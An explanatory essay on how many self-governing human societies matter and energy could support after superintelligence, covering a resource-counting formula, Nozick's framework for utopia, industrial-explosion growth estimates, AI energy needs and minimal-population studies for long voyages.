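# How many human societies matter and energy could support after superintelligence

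## What is being counted, and why would anyone want many societies?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including science, engineering and planning. Nobody has built it yet. Heads of AI companies who expect advanced AI soon usually promise cures for disease, better schooling and "radical abundance". Forethought is a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* argues that these promises fall far short of a complete vision, because the technology would also change society itself. The promises also leave open what the abundance would be for. One answer, older than the current interest in AI, is to give people who disagree about how to live enough room to live apart, each group by its own rules.

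Today, a group that wants to found a new society lacks most of what it needs: land, money, engineers, builders, machines, and the knowledge to make them work in a place where nobody has lived before. If superintelligent systems could design almost anything that physics allows and run the machines that build it, the group would no longer need to find know-how and labour. It would still need matter, energy and space, so the number of societies would depend on how much of these is available and how much each society uses.

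The binding constraint, in economics, is the one input in such a list whose shortage limits how much people can produce. A baker with flour for a hundred loaves and oven time for sixty can bake only sixty, and more flour would not help. The claim about superintelligence is that it would change which input is the binding constraint.

### What counts as one society

Here, a society is a group that lives by its own rules and culture, renews itself over generations, and can run its daily life without another group governing it. The number of societies on Earth today depends heavily on whether one distinguishes them by rules, by culture or by ability to carry on alone.

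If societies are counted by their rules, the total depends on which levels of government are included. The United Nations has 193 member states, but the fifty American states also write their own laws on tax, crime and guns, and so do provinces and many cities elsewhere. Counting by culture gives a larger number. Linguists recognise roughly 7,000 living languages, though language is only a rough stand-in for culture. Requiring that a society be able to carry on alone greatly reduces the total. Amish communities in the United States have their own rules of conduct and a distinct culture, but they live under American courts and trade with their neighbours. Most countries could not make all the medicines and microchips they use. If carrying on alone means surviving with no outside trade, the clear cases are a few isolated peoples, such as the Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands.

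That strict reading goes beyond the definition, which requires only self-government. A society that buys its microchips abroad can still govern itself. The choice of reading affects how many societies the available resources can support, because societies that trade can share a chip factory or a teaching hospital, while societies that must survive in isolation each need their own, and each copy uses up metal, power and space.

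A second ambiguity is whether copies count separately. Two self-governing towns with the same charter and customs are two societies if we count places, but one if we count ways of life. It is much easier to estimate how many places there could be, so the numbers here are counts of places. The number of different kinds of society could be lower, but not higher.

### The formula

The count needs three facts about each resource: how much there is, how much a society needs however few people live in it, and how much each further person needs. With these,

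N = min over resources i of R_i / (F_i + s × r_i)

N is the number of societies, R_i is the amount of resource i available, F_i is each society's fixed need for that resource, r_i is the need per person, and s is the number of people in each society. The denominator is the amount of resource i that one society needs, so the fraction is the number of societies that resource i alone could support. "Min" means taking the smallest of these fractions across all resources.

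Take an invented region with three resources and societies of 1,000 people each.

| Resource | Available (R) | Fixed need (F) | Need per person (r) | Need of one society | Societies supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 10,000 km² | 20 km² | 0.03 km² | 50 km² | 200 |
| Power | 5,000 MW | 10 MW | 0.01 MW | 20 MW | 250 |
| Metal | 30 million tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 300 |

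The region can hold 200 societies, and land is what limits the number. Doubling the power supply would not change it, while doubling the land would raise it only to 250, because power would then run out first.

The size of each society also matters. A society of 2,000 people needs 80 km² of land, so the region holds 125 of them. There are fewer societies, but the total population rises from 200,000 to 250,000 because fewer copies of the fixed equipment take up space. A single society covering the whole region could house about 333,000 people. Splitting the region into 200 societies of 1,000 therefore reduces the possible population by about 133,000, or 40 per cent, entirely because each society needs its own F.

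The formula also makes the claim about superintelligence more precise. For a realistic project today, the table would need a row for the working hours of engineers and builders, and in a desert or on the seabed that row would often give the smallest number. The claim is that after superintelligence it would never do so.

The calculation gives every society the same size and the same needs, which depend on a standard of living that somebody has to choose. Societies can draw on power for as long as its source lasts, but the stock of metal is limited, so the count holds over the long run only if they recycle. Treating each resource separately tends to give too low a count, because one resource can replace another. With enough power, for example, people can make fresh water from the sea or grow food indoors on less land. The real values of s and F are hard to determine, and small changes in them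 have a large effect on N.

### Nozick's argument for many utopias

Room for many societies matters only if people want more than one. The best-known argument that they do is in the last part of the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force and theft, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick offered the chapter on utopia as a separate argument for such a state, one that doesn't depend on his theory of individual rights.

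Nozick takes utopia to mean the best of all possible worlds, and then asks for whom it should be best, since "the best of all possible worlds for me will not be that for you." To find a sense in which a world could be best for everybody in it, he sets up a thought experiment. A person can imagine any world to live in, with any inhabitants, and it comes into being. The inhabitants have the same power, so those who would prefer to be elsewhere imagine a world of their own and leave. The first person may not like what remains and leave too. Many worlds will empty out. A world that keeps all its people is stable, which means that none of them can imagine another world they would rather live in and believe would last under the same rules.

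Stability rules out many worlds. If a man imagines a world in which he is absolute monarch, his subjects will leave, since they would do better in the same world without him. Any group that would do better on its own will also secede. Because a person can imagine any number of communities competing for her membership, Nozick argues, they will bid up their offers until she receives about as much as she adds, much as a worker does in a competitive labour market. He allows an exception when all the members of a world accept some other rule, such as equal shares. That rule then holds there, and anyone who objects moves to a world of people who share her view. To prevent an obvious cheat, he also bans imagining people whose strongest wish is to be one's slaves.

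The argument from stable worlds to many worlds also needs the premise that people rank worlds differently. Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia*, a close reconstruction of the chapter, notes that people may hold different values, or hold the same values and weigh them differently. John Danaher gives an example of the second case in *What is Utopia?* (2016), where two people agree that work and family both matter but disagree about which comes first. In either case, people who disagree about which world is best cannot all live in their best world together, so each group needs its own.

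In real life nobody can create worlds at will, so communities take their place. Nozick recommends a framework of common rules under which people may found, join and leave communities of any kind. The framework does not prescribe how to live. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* explains that the communities need not be libertarian, and that one might hold all its property in common while another puts a particular form of worship at the centre of public life.

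Nozick supports the premise that people differ mostly by appealing to the reader's sense of human variety. He lists some forty names, among them Socrates, Frank Sinatra, Buddha and Picasso, and asks whether one kind of life would suit them all. He also had a little data. In a 1978 essay, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he noted that about six per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a farming commune with shared property, when they could choose otherwise. That is decent evidence that people sort themselves when they can, but poor evidence that they need thousands of societies, since the other 94 per cent settled for the alternative. As Danaher stresses, the argument shows only that a single utopia is unlikely, not how many would be enough.

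Critics often object that the framework is less neutral than it looks, because it favours peaceful ideals over ones that call for conquest. Nozick distinguishes people who are content for others to live differently, missionaries who hope to persuade everyone, and imperialists who would force everyone into one pattern. The framework forbids what the imperialists want to do, and critics argue that Nozick can justify this only by bringing back the moral theory that the chapter was supposed to do without.

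Bader thinks the critics are wrong. He argues that the framework bans imperialist conduct but lets imperialist communities govern themselves exactly as their principles demand, so long as they don't control anyone else. If utopia has to be best for each person, he reasons, only wishes that everyone could satisfy at once can count, and the widest set of such wishes consists of those about one's own community. Wishes about how other people live conflict as soon as two people have opposite ones. This seems right as far as it goes, and it explains why excluding wishes about other people's lives isn't arbitrary, but it won't persuade the imperialist, who never agreed that utopia must be best for each person. Bader grants that any set of common rules imposes its ideals on those who would prefer another set. This matters for counting societies because more land or energy can't satisfy some wishes,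 such as the wish that nobody anywhere live in sin.

Bader also identifies a flaw in Nozick's test that he doesn't resolve. The test considers only whether the people now in a community would rather be elsewhere, so a ruler could pass it by killing those who want to leave or by altering their minds until they want to stay. Danaher proposes counting only preferences that are authentically a person's own, but admits that there is no agreed test for which ones are. This flaw is more serious in a world with superintelligence than it was in 1974, since tools for shaping what people want would presumably be better.

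### Archipelago and the waiting room

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander (2014) recalls that Nozick reached the idea from libertarian principles, the blogger Mencius Moldbug from conservative ones, and he from liberal ones, before he had heard of the other two. His version started as an online game in which about two dozen players invented small states under a world government. The players created liberal democracies, monastic orders, socialist communes, tribes of cannibals, and a copy of Plato's Republic in a giant cave.

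Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about politics and science, gives a reason to want Nozick's many societies rather than one tolerant society in which people with different ideals live side by side and leave each other alone. He argues that neighbours shape each other's choices even when nobody uses force. More people smoke where there are tobacco billboards. When he was on a diet and colleagues left open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, his freedom to refuse them did him little good. Some people want surroundings that they can have only if everyone nearby cooperates. But if the law may ban such indirect harms, every faction has a reason to capture the law and ban whatever it thinks corrupting, which leads to the kind of struggle that toleration was meant to end. Separate communities let each group have its shared norms without anyone having to settle which norms are right.

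*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. A central government has few duties but a strong army, to which every community contributes. It prevents wars and cross-border pollution, keeps unwanted media out of communities, guarantees by force if necessary that anyone may leave, and teaches every child that leaving is possible. Whether any government could do this without failing or taking over is a large, separate question.

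Alexander does not think the scheme practical, partly because the real world lacks its main advantage, "a vast frontier of unsettled land". Superintelligence might relieve that shortage, but more land would not solve the other problem he raises. Americans can already move between fifty states with quite different laws, or try for a country whose policies they prefer, but hardly any move for political reasons, because friends, family, jobs and property keep them where they are. Bader argues more generally that when moving is hard, people may stay in a community they don't think best, so their staying proves little. Cheap transport and free housing would make moving easier, but people could still be separated from their families. They may therefore fill far fewer societies than the formula allows.

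Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes a similar arrangement in *Visualizing Utopia* to address a different problem. He had noticed that descriptions of utopia nearly always put readers off because they sound dull, uniform or alien. He describes a range of worlds, from the present one without clear evils such as cancer and hunger to one where everybody feels constant bliss, and expects few readers to be satisfied with any single one. So he adds a world with a waiting room and four doors, each leading to one of the other worlds. Each citizen picks a door and a procedure for reconsidering later, and anyone may design another world and add a door to it.

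He finds this more satisfying than any of the four worlds behind the doors, but says only that it might work for everyone. The scheme depends heavily on digital people, which are minds with human-like thought that run on computers. If such minds are possible, founding a society this way takes computing hardware, electricity and hardly any land, so the rows of the table change completely.

### The case for a single society

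In Nozick's argument, variety is not good in itself. Bader explicitly says that communities should differ only as far as people's preferences differ, and that if everyone came to want the same institutions, a collection of different ones would be worse than one uniform community. N therefore measures capacity and should not be used as a target. If the invented region has room for 200 societies but its people's wishes fall into a dozen kinds, any society beyond the twelfth would be a copy. Copies may still be useful to people who like small communities, but not because they add variety. Some people enjoy knowing that others live quite differently, and for them a varied world is better for that reason alone. Bader replies that this gives no reason for variety to anyone who doesn't share the taste.

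A more demanding opponent holds that there is a right way to live together and that people can be mistaken about it. David Chapman, on his site Meaningness, calls this view universalism and regards it as the main ideological obstacle to anything like Archipelago. For a universalist, one just society is worth more than a thousand societies, some of them cruel, and a framework that lets people found whatever they like will certainly produce some cruel ones. Nozick concedes that the principle all members of one of his imagined worlds accept might be "atrocious".

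His reply to the universalist is that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, nobody could work out its details in advance. He imagines cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and asks why the reader's own attempt should be any less comic. He thinks it would be better to try many communities and keep those that people choose to stay in. Bader thinks this is a good argument with limited reach. The framework allows experiments without requiring them, so people might try too few, and in some circumstances another arrangement could search better. The argument also supports variety only until the search succeeds.

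Superintelligence weakens this reply further. A system far better than any human at social science might predict how a proposed society would turn out, so fewer people would have to live through the failures. It would weaken Nozick's first argument much less. If different people really have different best lives, better knowledge would show which community suits whom, and there would still be many communities. The dispute between one society and many therefore depends on whether the differences between people are mostly errors, which knowledge would remove, or mostly differences in what is good for them, and engineering can't settle that question.

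Some people would rather not choose between the two pictures. They would solve the worst problem at hand, then the next one, without deciding society's final shape. The writer Kevin Kelly called this approach protopianism, and the philosopher Karl Popper called it piecemeal engineering. Forethought sees merit in it but thinks it insufficient for the arrival of superintelligence, when many large problems would come at once and somebody would have to decide which to put first.

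The last consideration in favor of a single society is that it can house more people. In the invented region, one society housed about 333,000 people, while 200 societies housed 200,000. Anyone who thinks that more good lives make the world better will count the difference as a loss. The loss is smaller when each society's fixed need is smaller. If each society's equipment took up 1 km² instead of 20, and the other figures stayed the same, there would be enough land for 322 societies but only enough power for 250.

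## Would superintelligence remove intelligence as the limit on building?

Suppose a thousand people want to build a town in an empty desert. They need a design, skilled workers, and managers to make sure the pipes arrive before the plumbers, as well as machines, materials and energy. The argument that superintelligence would change what limits building depends on which of these would still be scarce.

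Design and management are mostly thinking, so an AI that thinks far better than the best engineers and managers could do both. It could also supply the skill in skilled labour, at first by instructing untrained workers and later by controlling robots. Machines are harder to supply because people make them today. But if robots could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them, the number of machines could grow without any more people. Building the town would then require only materials, energy and a site.

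In *The Duplicator*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a machine that copies people, to show how much of the present economy depends on a shortage of talent. A few people have a mix of skills, knowledge and contacts that nobody else can match, and many others spend their working lives saving those people's time. An economy that could copy those few people would no longer need to be organised around them.

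The argument could fail if robots never manage all the work of making more robots, or if some small task that AI can't do holds up everything else. Speed would affect how long people wait for new societies more than how many there could eventually be.

### Factories that build factories

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the growth to start before there are many robots. In the first stage they describe, AI systems direct human workers, which alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

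A tenfold gain is a lot to expect from better instructions. Figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, show that copying the best existing practice could supply little of it. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms nine in ten of its rivals gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Management, research, computing and workers' education account for about a third of the spread between good plants and bad ones. If the average plant matched the better one on those factors, its output would rise by roughly 17 per cent. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from new production methods, from plants that run day and night, or from office workers who move to factories and building sites after AI takes over their desk work.

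In the next stage, robots replace human physical labor. Davidson and Hadshar argue that with current physical technology, and with AI doing all the thinking, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. The copying would then speed up, because producers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them (Wright's law). They think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

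If the robots first take one year to double in number, and their growth rate doubles after every doubling, the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on, which adds up to two years. If the growth rate doubles only after every fifth doubling, the total is ten years. Either way, the formula gives infinitely many robots at the end of that time, so a physical limit must stop the process first. Davidson and Hadshar's final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics permits. They suggest such machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, as many living things already do.

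Energy could limit building to a slower pace. One reader objected that factories running on solar panels must first collect as much energy as it took to make the panels. Suppose a panel takes six months to collect the energy needed to make another. Even if every panel's output went into making more panels, their number would take at least about four months to double. A better designer could reduce the energy needed to make a panel, but not to zero.

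### How Binder calculates the copying time

Binder worked out the speed of an industrial explosion from government statistics. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to produce aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

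An invented economy with one industry shows the principle. Each $100 of annual output uses up $50 of materials and power and needs $70 of equipment, of which $5 wears out every year. That leaves $45. If nobody consumes any of it, the economy can buy $45 of new equipment a year for every $70 it already has, and so grows by 64 per cent a year. In general,

g = (1 − a − d) / b

where g is the growth rate, a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b is the value of equipment needed for each dollar of annual output. At 64 per cent, compounding continuously, the economy doubles in about 13 months.

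A real economy has hundreds of industries, so a and b become large grids of numbers, with an entry for each pair of industries. Binder looks for the mix of industries that can expand fastest while all of them grow at the same pace. Economists call that pace the von Neumann growth rate. In this mix, construction rises from today's 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5 per cent and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, while most consumer services disappear from the calculation.

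Today's economy cannot grow like this because there would be nobody to work in the new factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder assumes that machines do all the work but otherwise keeps 2017 methods. The doubling times below are converted from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

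| Assumption added | Plants staffed day and night, with normal stops for maintenance | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a price | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy take more equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| New factories and machines take time to install | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

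Robots add little to the cost because they would be cheap for the work they do. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder claims in his later essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would make no significant difference. By his own figures, though, it would lengthen the doubling time with plants staffed day and night from about 11 months to 18, before counting any delays.

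Changing production methods would speed up growth. An economy without human workers needs no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. It would also build flimsier equipment, since a machine meant to last thirty years is a poor use of steel if the economy doubles every year. American industry needed less equipment per unit of output in 1947, when it used more workers, and cheap robot labour would make some of those old methods attractive again. Binder estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but he describes them as a loose collection of uncertain effects.

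Building would be slower at first, because the factories that make robots hardly exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, and robot production reaches tens of millions a year within a few years. Giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings.

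Chip-making might be a bottleneck that the tables don't show. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that extra spending might not speed up production of the most advanced chips much, because the process is so intricate and the machines take so long to build. Binder replied that chip-making is a small part of the physical capital needed, and that an economy can make up for long delays by starting more chip factories earlier. He also admitted that he had not looked into it in detail and that a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck.

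A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. An all-electric economy with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months on solar power or 17 on nuclear, compared with 11 for one running on cheap fossil fuel. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic. Minerals matter much less. Using lower-grade copper, iron and other ores would reduce a growth rate of 79 per cent by only about two percentage points.

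In Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder shows that if machines could do all the work, neither mines nor factories would hold growth down to today's pace. He assumes full automation from the start, so a person who reposted the interview fairly commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. On Earth, the waste heat from all this production would eventually limit growth too.

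### What one scarce input can do

More flour was no use to the baker whose oven was full, because flour can't stand in for an oven. Most inputs, though, can replace one another to some extent, and economists measure how easily with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. The usual formula, for two inputs of equal importance, is

Y = (½ T^ρ + ½ M^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, T is thinking of every kind, and M is machines, materials and energy combined. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(T × M). Suppose T and M both start at 1, so output is also 1, and then T grows a thousandfold while M stays the same.

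| σ | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and more thinking can raise output only up to a ceiling. The ceiling depends on σ and on the plentiful input's initial share of costs. If σ is 0.5 and that share is 2 per cent, an unlimited supply of the input raises output by about 2 per cent.

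Suppose instead that robots also let M double every year. With σ at 0.5 and a thousand times the thinking, each of the first few doublings of M nearly doubles output. After ten years M is 1,024 and output is about 1,000. If M had grown as much while thinking stayed at 1, output would have stayed just under 2. The arithmetic is therefore evidence against fast growth from clever software alone, but not against fast growth when machines multiply as well.

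The less easily thinking can replace matter and energy, the stronger the case for using those resources to estimate how many societies could exist. If thinking could easily replace them, a good enough designer could build a town out of almost nothing, and resources would hardly limit the number of towns.

### Weak links

Economists who study growth have pressed the objection in the past year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into many tasks that a person or a machine can do, and set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. In their simplest version, if every task but one is available in unlimited amounts, total output equals the amount of the remaining task. They call tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

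Their account of the past fits this picture. They estimate that since 1950 machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, growth came mainly from handing tasks over to machines that kept improving. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of all past economic growth to automation.

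In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future*, also published in 2026, that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

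The critics mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute its assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks alike, whereas firms would have every reason to aim research at the tasks holding them back. He also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow quickly, since the main drag in the model is the slow growth of human labour. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the economists' fastest case, mainly on the expectation that automation will come earlier.

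Binder replies that workers can change jobs. If people must still do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before there is a labor shortage. He expects that somebody would have automated the last task by then. This argument works for tasks that most people can learn, such as packing or inspection. It works much less well if only a few thousand specialists can do the last task, unless AI can train others quickly.

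For Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes only after the last weak links are automated, and Binder assumes that they have been. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks will resist automation. Binder's machine economy doesn't need babysitters, singers or lawyers, so it can double every year even if people insist on human ones. A new society would want such people, but it would bring them along. If its members look after their own children and write their own laws, those tasks don't limit how many societies there can be. Tasks in mining, construction, power generation and machine-building could limit the number, because a new society would depend on them and could not easily do them itself.

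### Experiments, permits and equipment that lasts

Some work takes a fixed time however clever the worker is. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed the main limits on what intelligence can achieve. Experiments on cells, animals and people run at their own pace. Data may not exist, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, and people's laws and habits slow the use of things that work. Physical laws set limits that intelligence cannot change. Amodei expected these factors to limit progress heavily at first and AI to find ways round most of them later, but not physical laws.

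*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI's total thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's, and argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It too expects uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science speeding up most, and drug development and particle physics lagging because their experiments are slow or costly.

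Much of what a desert town needs requires no research, and Binder's calculation assumes none. Settlement beyond the Earth does require it. Finding out whether people can raise healthy children in a sealed habitat would take as long as a childhood, and simulation could shorten the wait only if people trusted it.

Permits are the delay most people know first-hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice. Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder claims that the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That holds up if regulation means delay, since in his first calculation the economy still doubles in about 18 months when every building is delayed by two years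 and every machine by six months. But his faster estimates assume that AI removes regulatory delay altogether.

An outright ban would have a much larger effect than a delay. Binder doubts that one could last, because an automated economy could develop almost anywhere, and a country that refused would see its neighbours become vastly richer. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) had already included regulation among nine objections worth weighing. A twenty-year ban would only delay reaching the number of societies that could eventually exist, but it would matter more to the people who lived through it. The rules a government makes about robots will also affect who owns them.

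Equipment itself takes time to build, and this matters more as growth gets faster. Binder shows why with a simple model. Let each machine produce enough in a year to make c new machines, and let every new machine take L years to build and install. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = c × e^(−gL)

With c equal to 1 and no delay, the stock of machines doubles in about eight months. A one-year delay stretches that to 15 months. If AI designed machines ten times as productive, the stock would double in 25 days without a delay but in about five months with a one-year delay, so the delay would cancel most of the improvement. Once growth is fast, shortening the delay speeds it up more than improving the machines does, which is one reason to expect a fast-growing economy to build cheap, simple things. Concrete still has to set, and a new chip plant still needs months of adjustment before it works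 well.

### Would the AI itself use too much energy?

Energy might also run out at the start, if a superintelligence needed more of it than anyone can generate. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argued that it would, and put the claim in an equation:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power a human brain uses, which they take as 12 watts. The factor f is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain to do the same thinking. G is the number of people whose combined thinking the AI has to match, and s is how far it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

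Everything hangs on f. Stiefel and Coggan took it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, and needed more than eight hours for one second of brain activity. Scaled up to a human brain's 100 billion neurons, the power comes to 2.7 gigawatts. From this they concluded that the brain is 900 million times as efficient as the computer, and then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than life. That gives an f of 27 trillion. (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, a quarter of their figure, but a factor of four hardly matters here.)

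An AI that surpassed one person threefold would then need about 10^15 watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. One that surpassed all eight billion people would need nearly 10^25 watts. Stiefel and Coggan concluded that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with present computer designs.

The weak point is the assumption that a thinking machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of living cells. Stiefel and Coggan defended it by arguing that written text doesn't prove human-like intelligence and that a machine would still have to do as much computation as a brain. Since then, AI systems have begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for years, without simulating neurons. These systems aren't superintelligent, so they don't refute the conclusion outright, but they show that a machine can do difficult intellectual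 work with a tiny fraction of the energy that the equation requires.

Binder's figures for current hardware give a very different f. An eight-chip server performs about 30 quadrillion operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that one quadrillion operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain, which would take 400 watts on this hardware, 33 times what the brain uses. With this f, an AI that surpassed one person threefold would draw 1.2 kilowatts, about as much as a toaster. One that surpassed all of humanity threefold would draw about 10 trillion watts, some eight times American generating capacity, which an industrial explosion would supply after three or four doublings. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range that runs about a hundredfold in either direction. At the top of that range, matching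 all of humanity would be out of reach for much longer, but an AI wouldn't need to do that to build towns.

### AI in research

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI can do human work is much stronger for thinking than for physical work. Binder, writing in August 2026, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to list the tasks that industry automated each year, a step they call heroic. Binder says AI helped heavily with his technical appendices, which he describes as less polished than the main text. He also says that he has tried and failed to automate his own job, and that current systems are not close to doing everything a person can.

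Mathematics and programming may make AI look more capable than it is overall, because a researcher can check a proof or run a program almost at once, at little cost, without building anything. AI's success there fits the uneven pattern that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and is weaker evidence of what it can do in fields where researchers must wait for experiments.

It is unclear how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of equipment, even in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses yearly data from AI companies to estimate σ between researchers' thinking and computing power. One version of the estimate is 2.58, which would mean that clever researchers can largely do without more chips. Another, which accounts for the size of frontier experiments, is −0.10. A negative σ has no economic meaning, but this one is statistically indistinguishable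 from zero, which is the baker's case. Each estimate rests on only 27 observations, too few to settle which row of the table applies to AI research, let alone to the economy.

### Robots in physical work

Binder expects capable robots mainly because people can already operate machines from a distance. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated that way. He argues that operating a robot is remote work, so an AI that can do every remote job can operate robots. The conclusion follows, but the premise is demanding. An AI might write excellent reports and designs but lack a welder's fast, fine control, and then it could not do every remote job.

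Robots can do only modest things so far. Binder lists systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models that fly drones and direct robot arms. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, while full-sized models have mostly cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tesla reportedly aims to charge $20,000, and Binder's $30,000 robot is a projection from the cost of mass-producing cars. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself without human workers.

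*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* makes the strongest theoretical case that physical work could remain a bottleneck. Moravec's paradox is that some things that are easy for people, such as walking over rough ground or picking up a wet glass, are hard for machines. In the paper's model, if the economy's computing power has an upper limit, human labour can remain essential as long as some physical task is very expensive to automate. If computing power can grow without limit, human labour stays essential only if at least one indispensable physical task is infinitely expensive to automate.

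Automating pipe-laying or crane repair is unlikely to be infinitely expensive, since human bodies already do both on about a hundred watts. It is much more likely to stay very expensive for decades, in which case the desert town would still be waiting for plumbers long after the AI had finished the drawings.

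## How few people and how much equipment does a society need?

The invented region's values for s, the number of people in each society, and F, its fixed need, were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Realistic values have to come from studies of what a group needs to sustain itself. Most of these studies concern spaceships, because planning a voyage of several centuries requires knowing how many people could manage without outside help.

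A group can die out because it has too few healthy children. It can also have too few people to do the work, lose skills that nobody passed on, or lack the factories needed for a modern standard of living. Each danger sets a different minimum for the number of people or amount of equipment.

### Healthy children

The best-known low figure is 98 people. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest known planet outside the solar system, on a ship with room for 500. For each year, the simulation randomly determined who died and which couples had a child. It banned children between relatives, though the ban can only have covered close kin, since after enough generations all the descendants of 98 people are cousins. The voyage was run a hundred times for each number of founders. With 50 founders, about half the voyages ended in extinction.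 With 68, between 94 and 98 per cent succeeded, and with 98 all of them did.

The ship leaves with 98 people, but its population grows to about 450 and stays there, so the simulation doesn't show that a group could remain at 98 for thousands of years. The result also depends on strict birth control. Women have three children on average while there is space, but once the ship is nine-tenths full, nobody may conceive until somebody dies. When Marin and Beluffi instead fixed the average at two children throughout, even a ship that left with 14,000 people was empty after about 1,300 years. The simulation includes only one disaster, which kills three in ten people in year 2500, when the ship is full. A hundred successes in a hundred runs are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation and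 the chance loss of gene variants in small populations.

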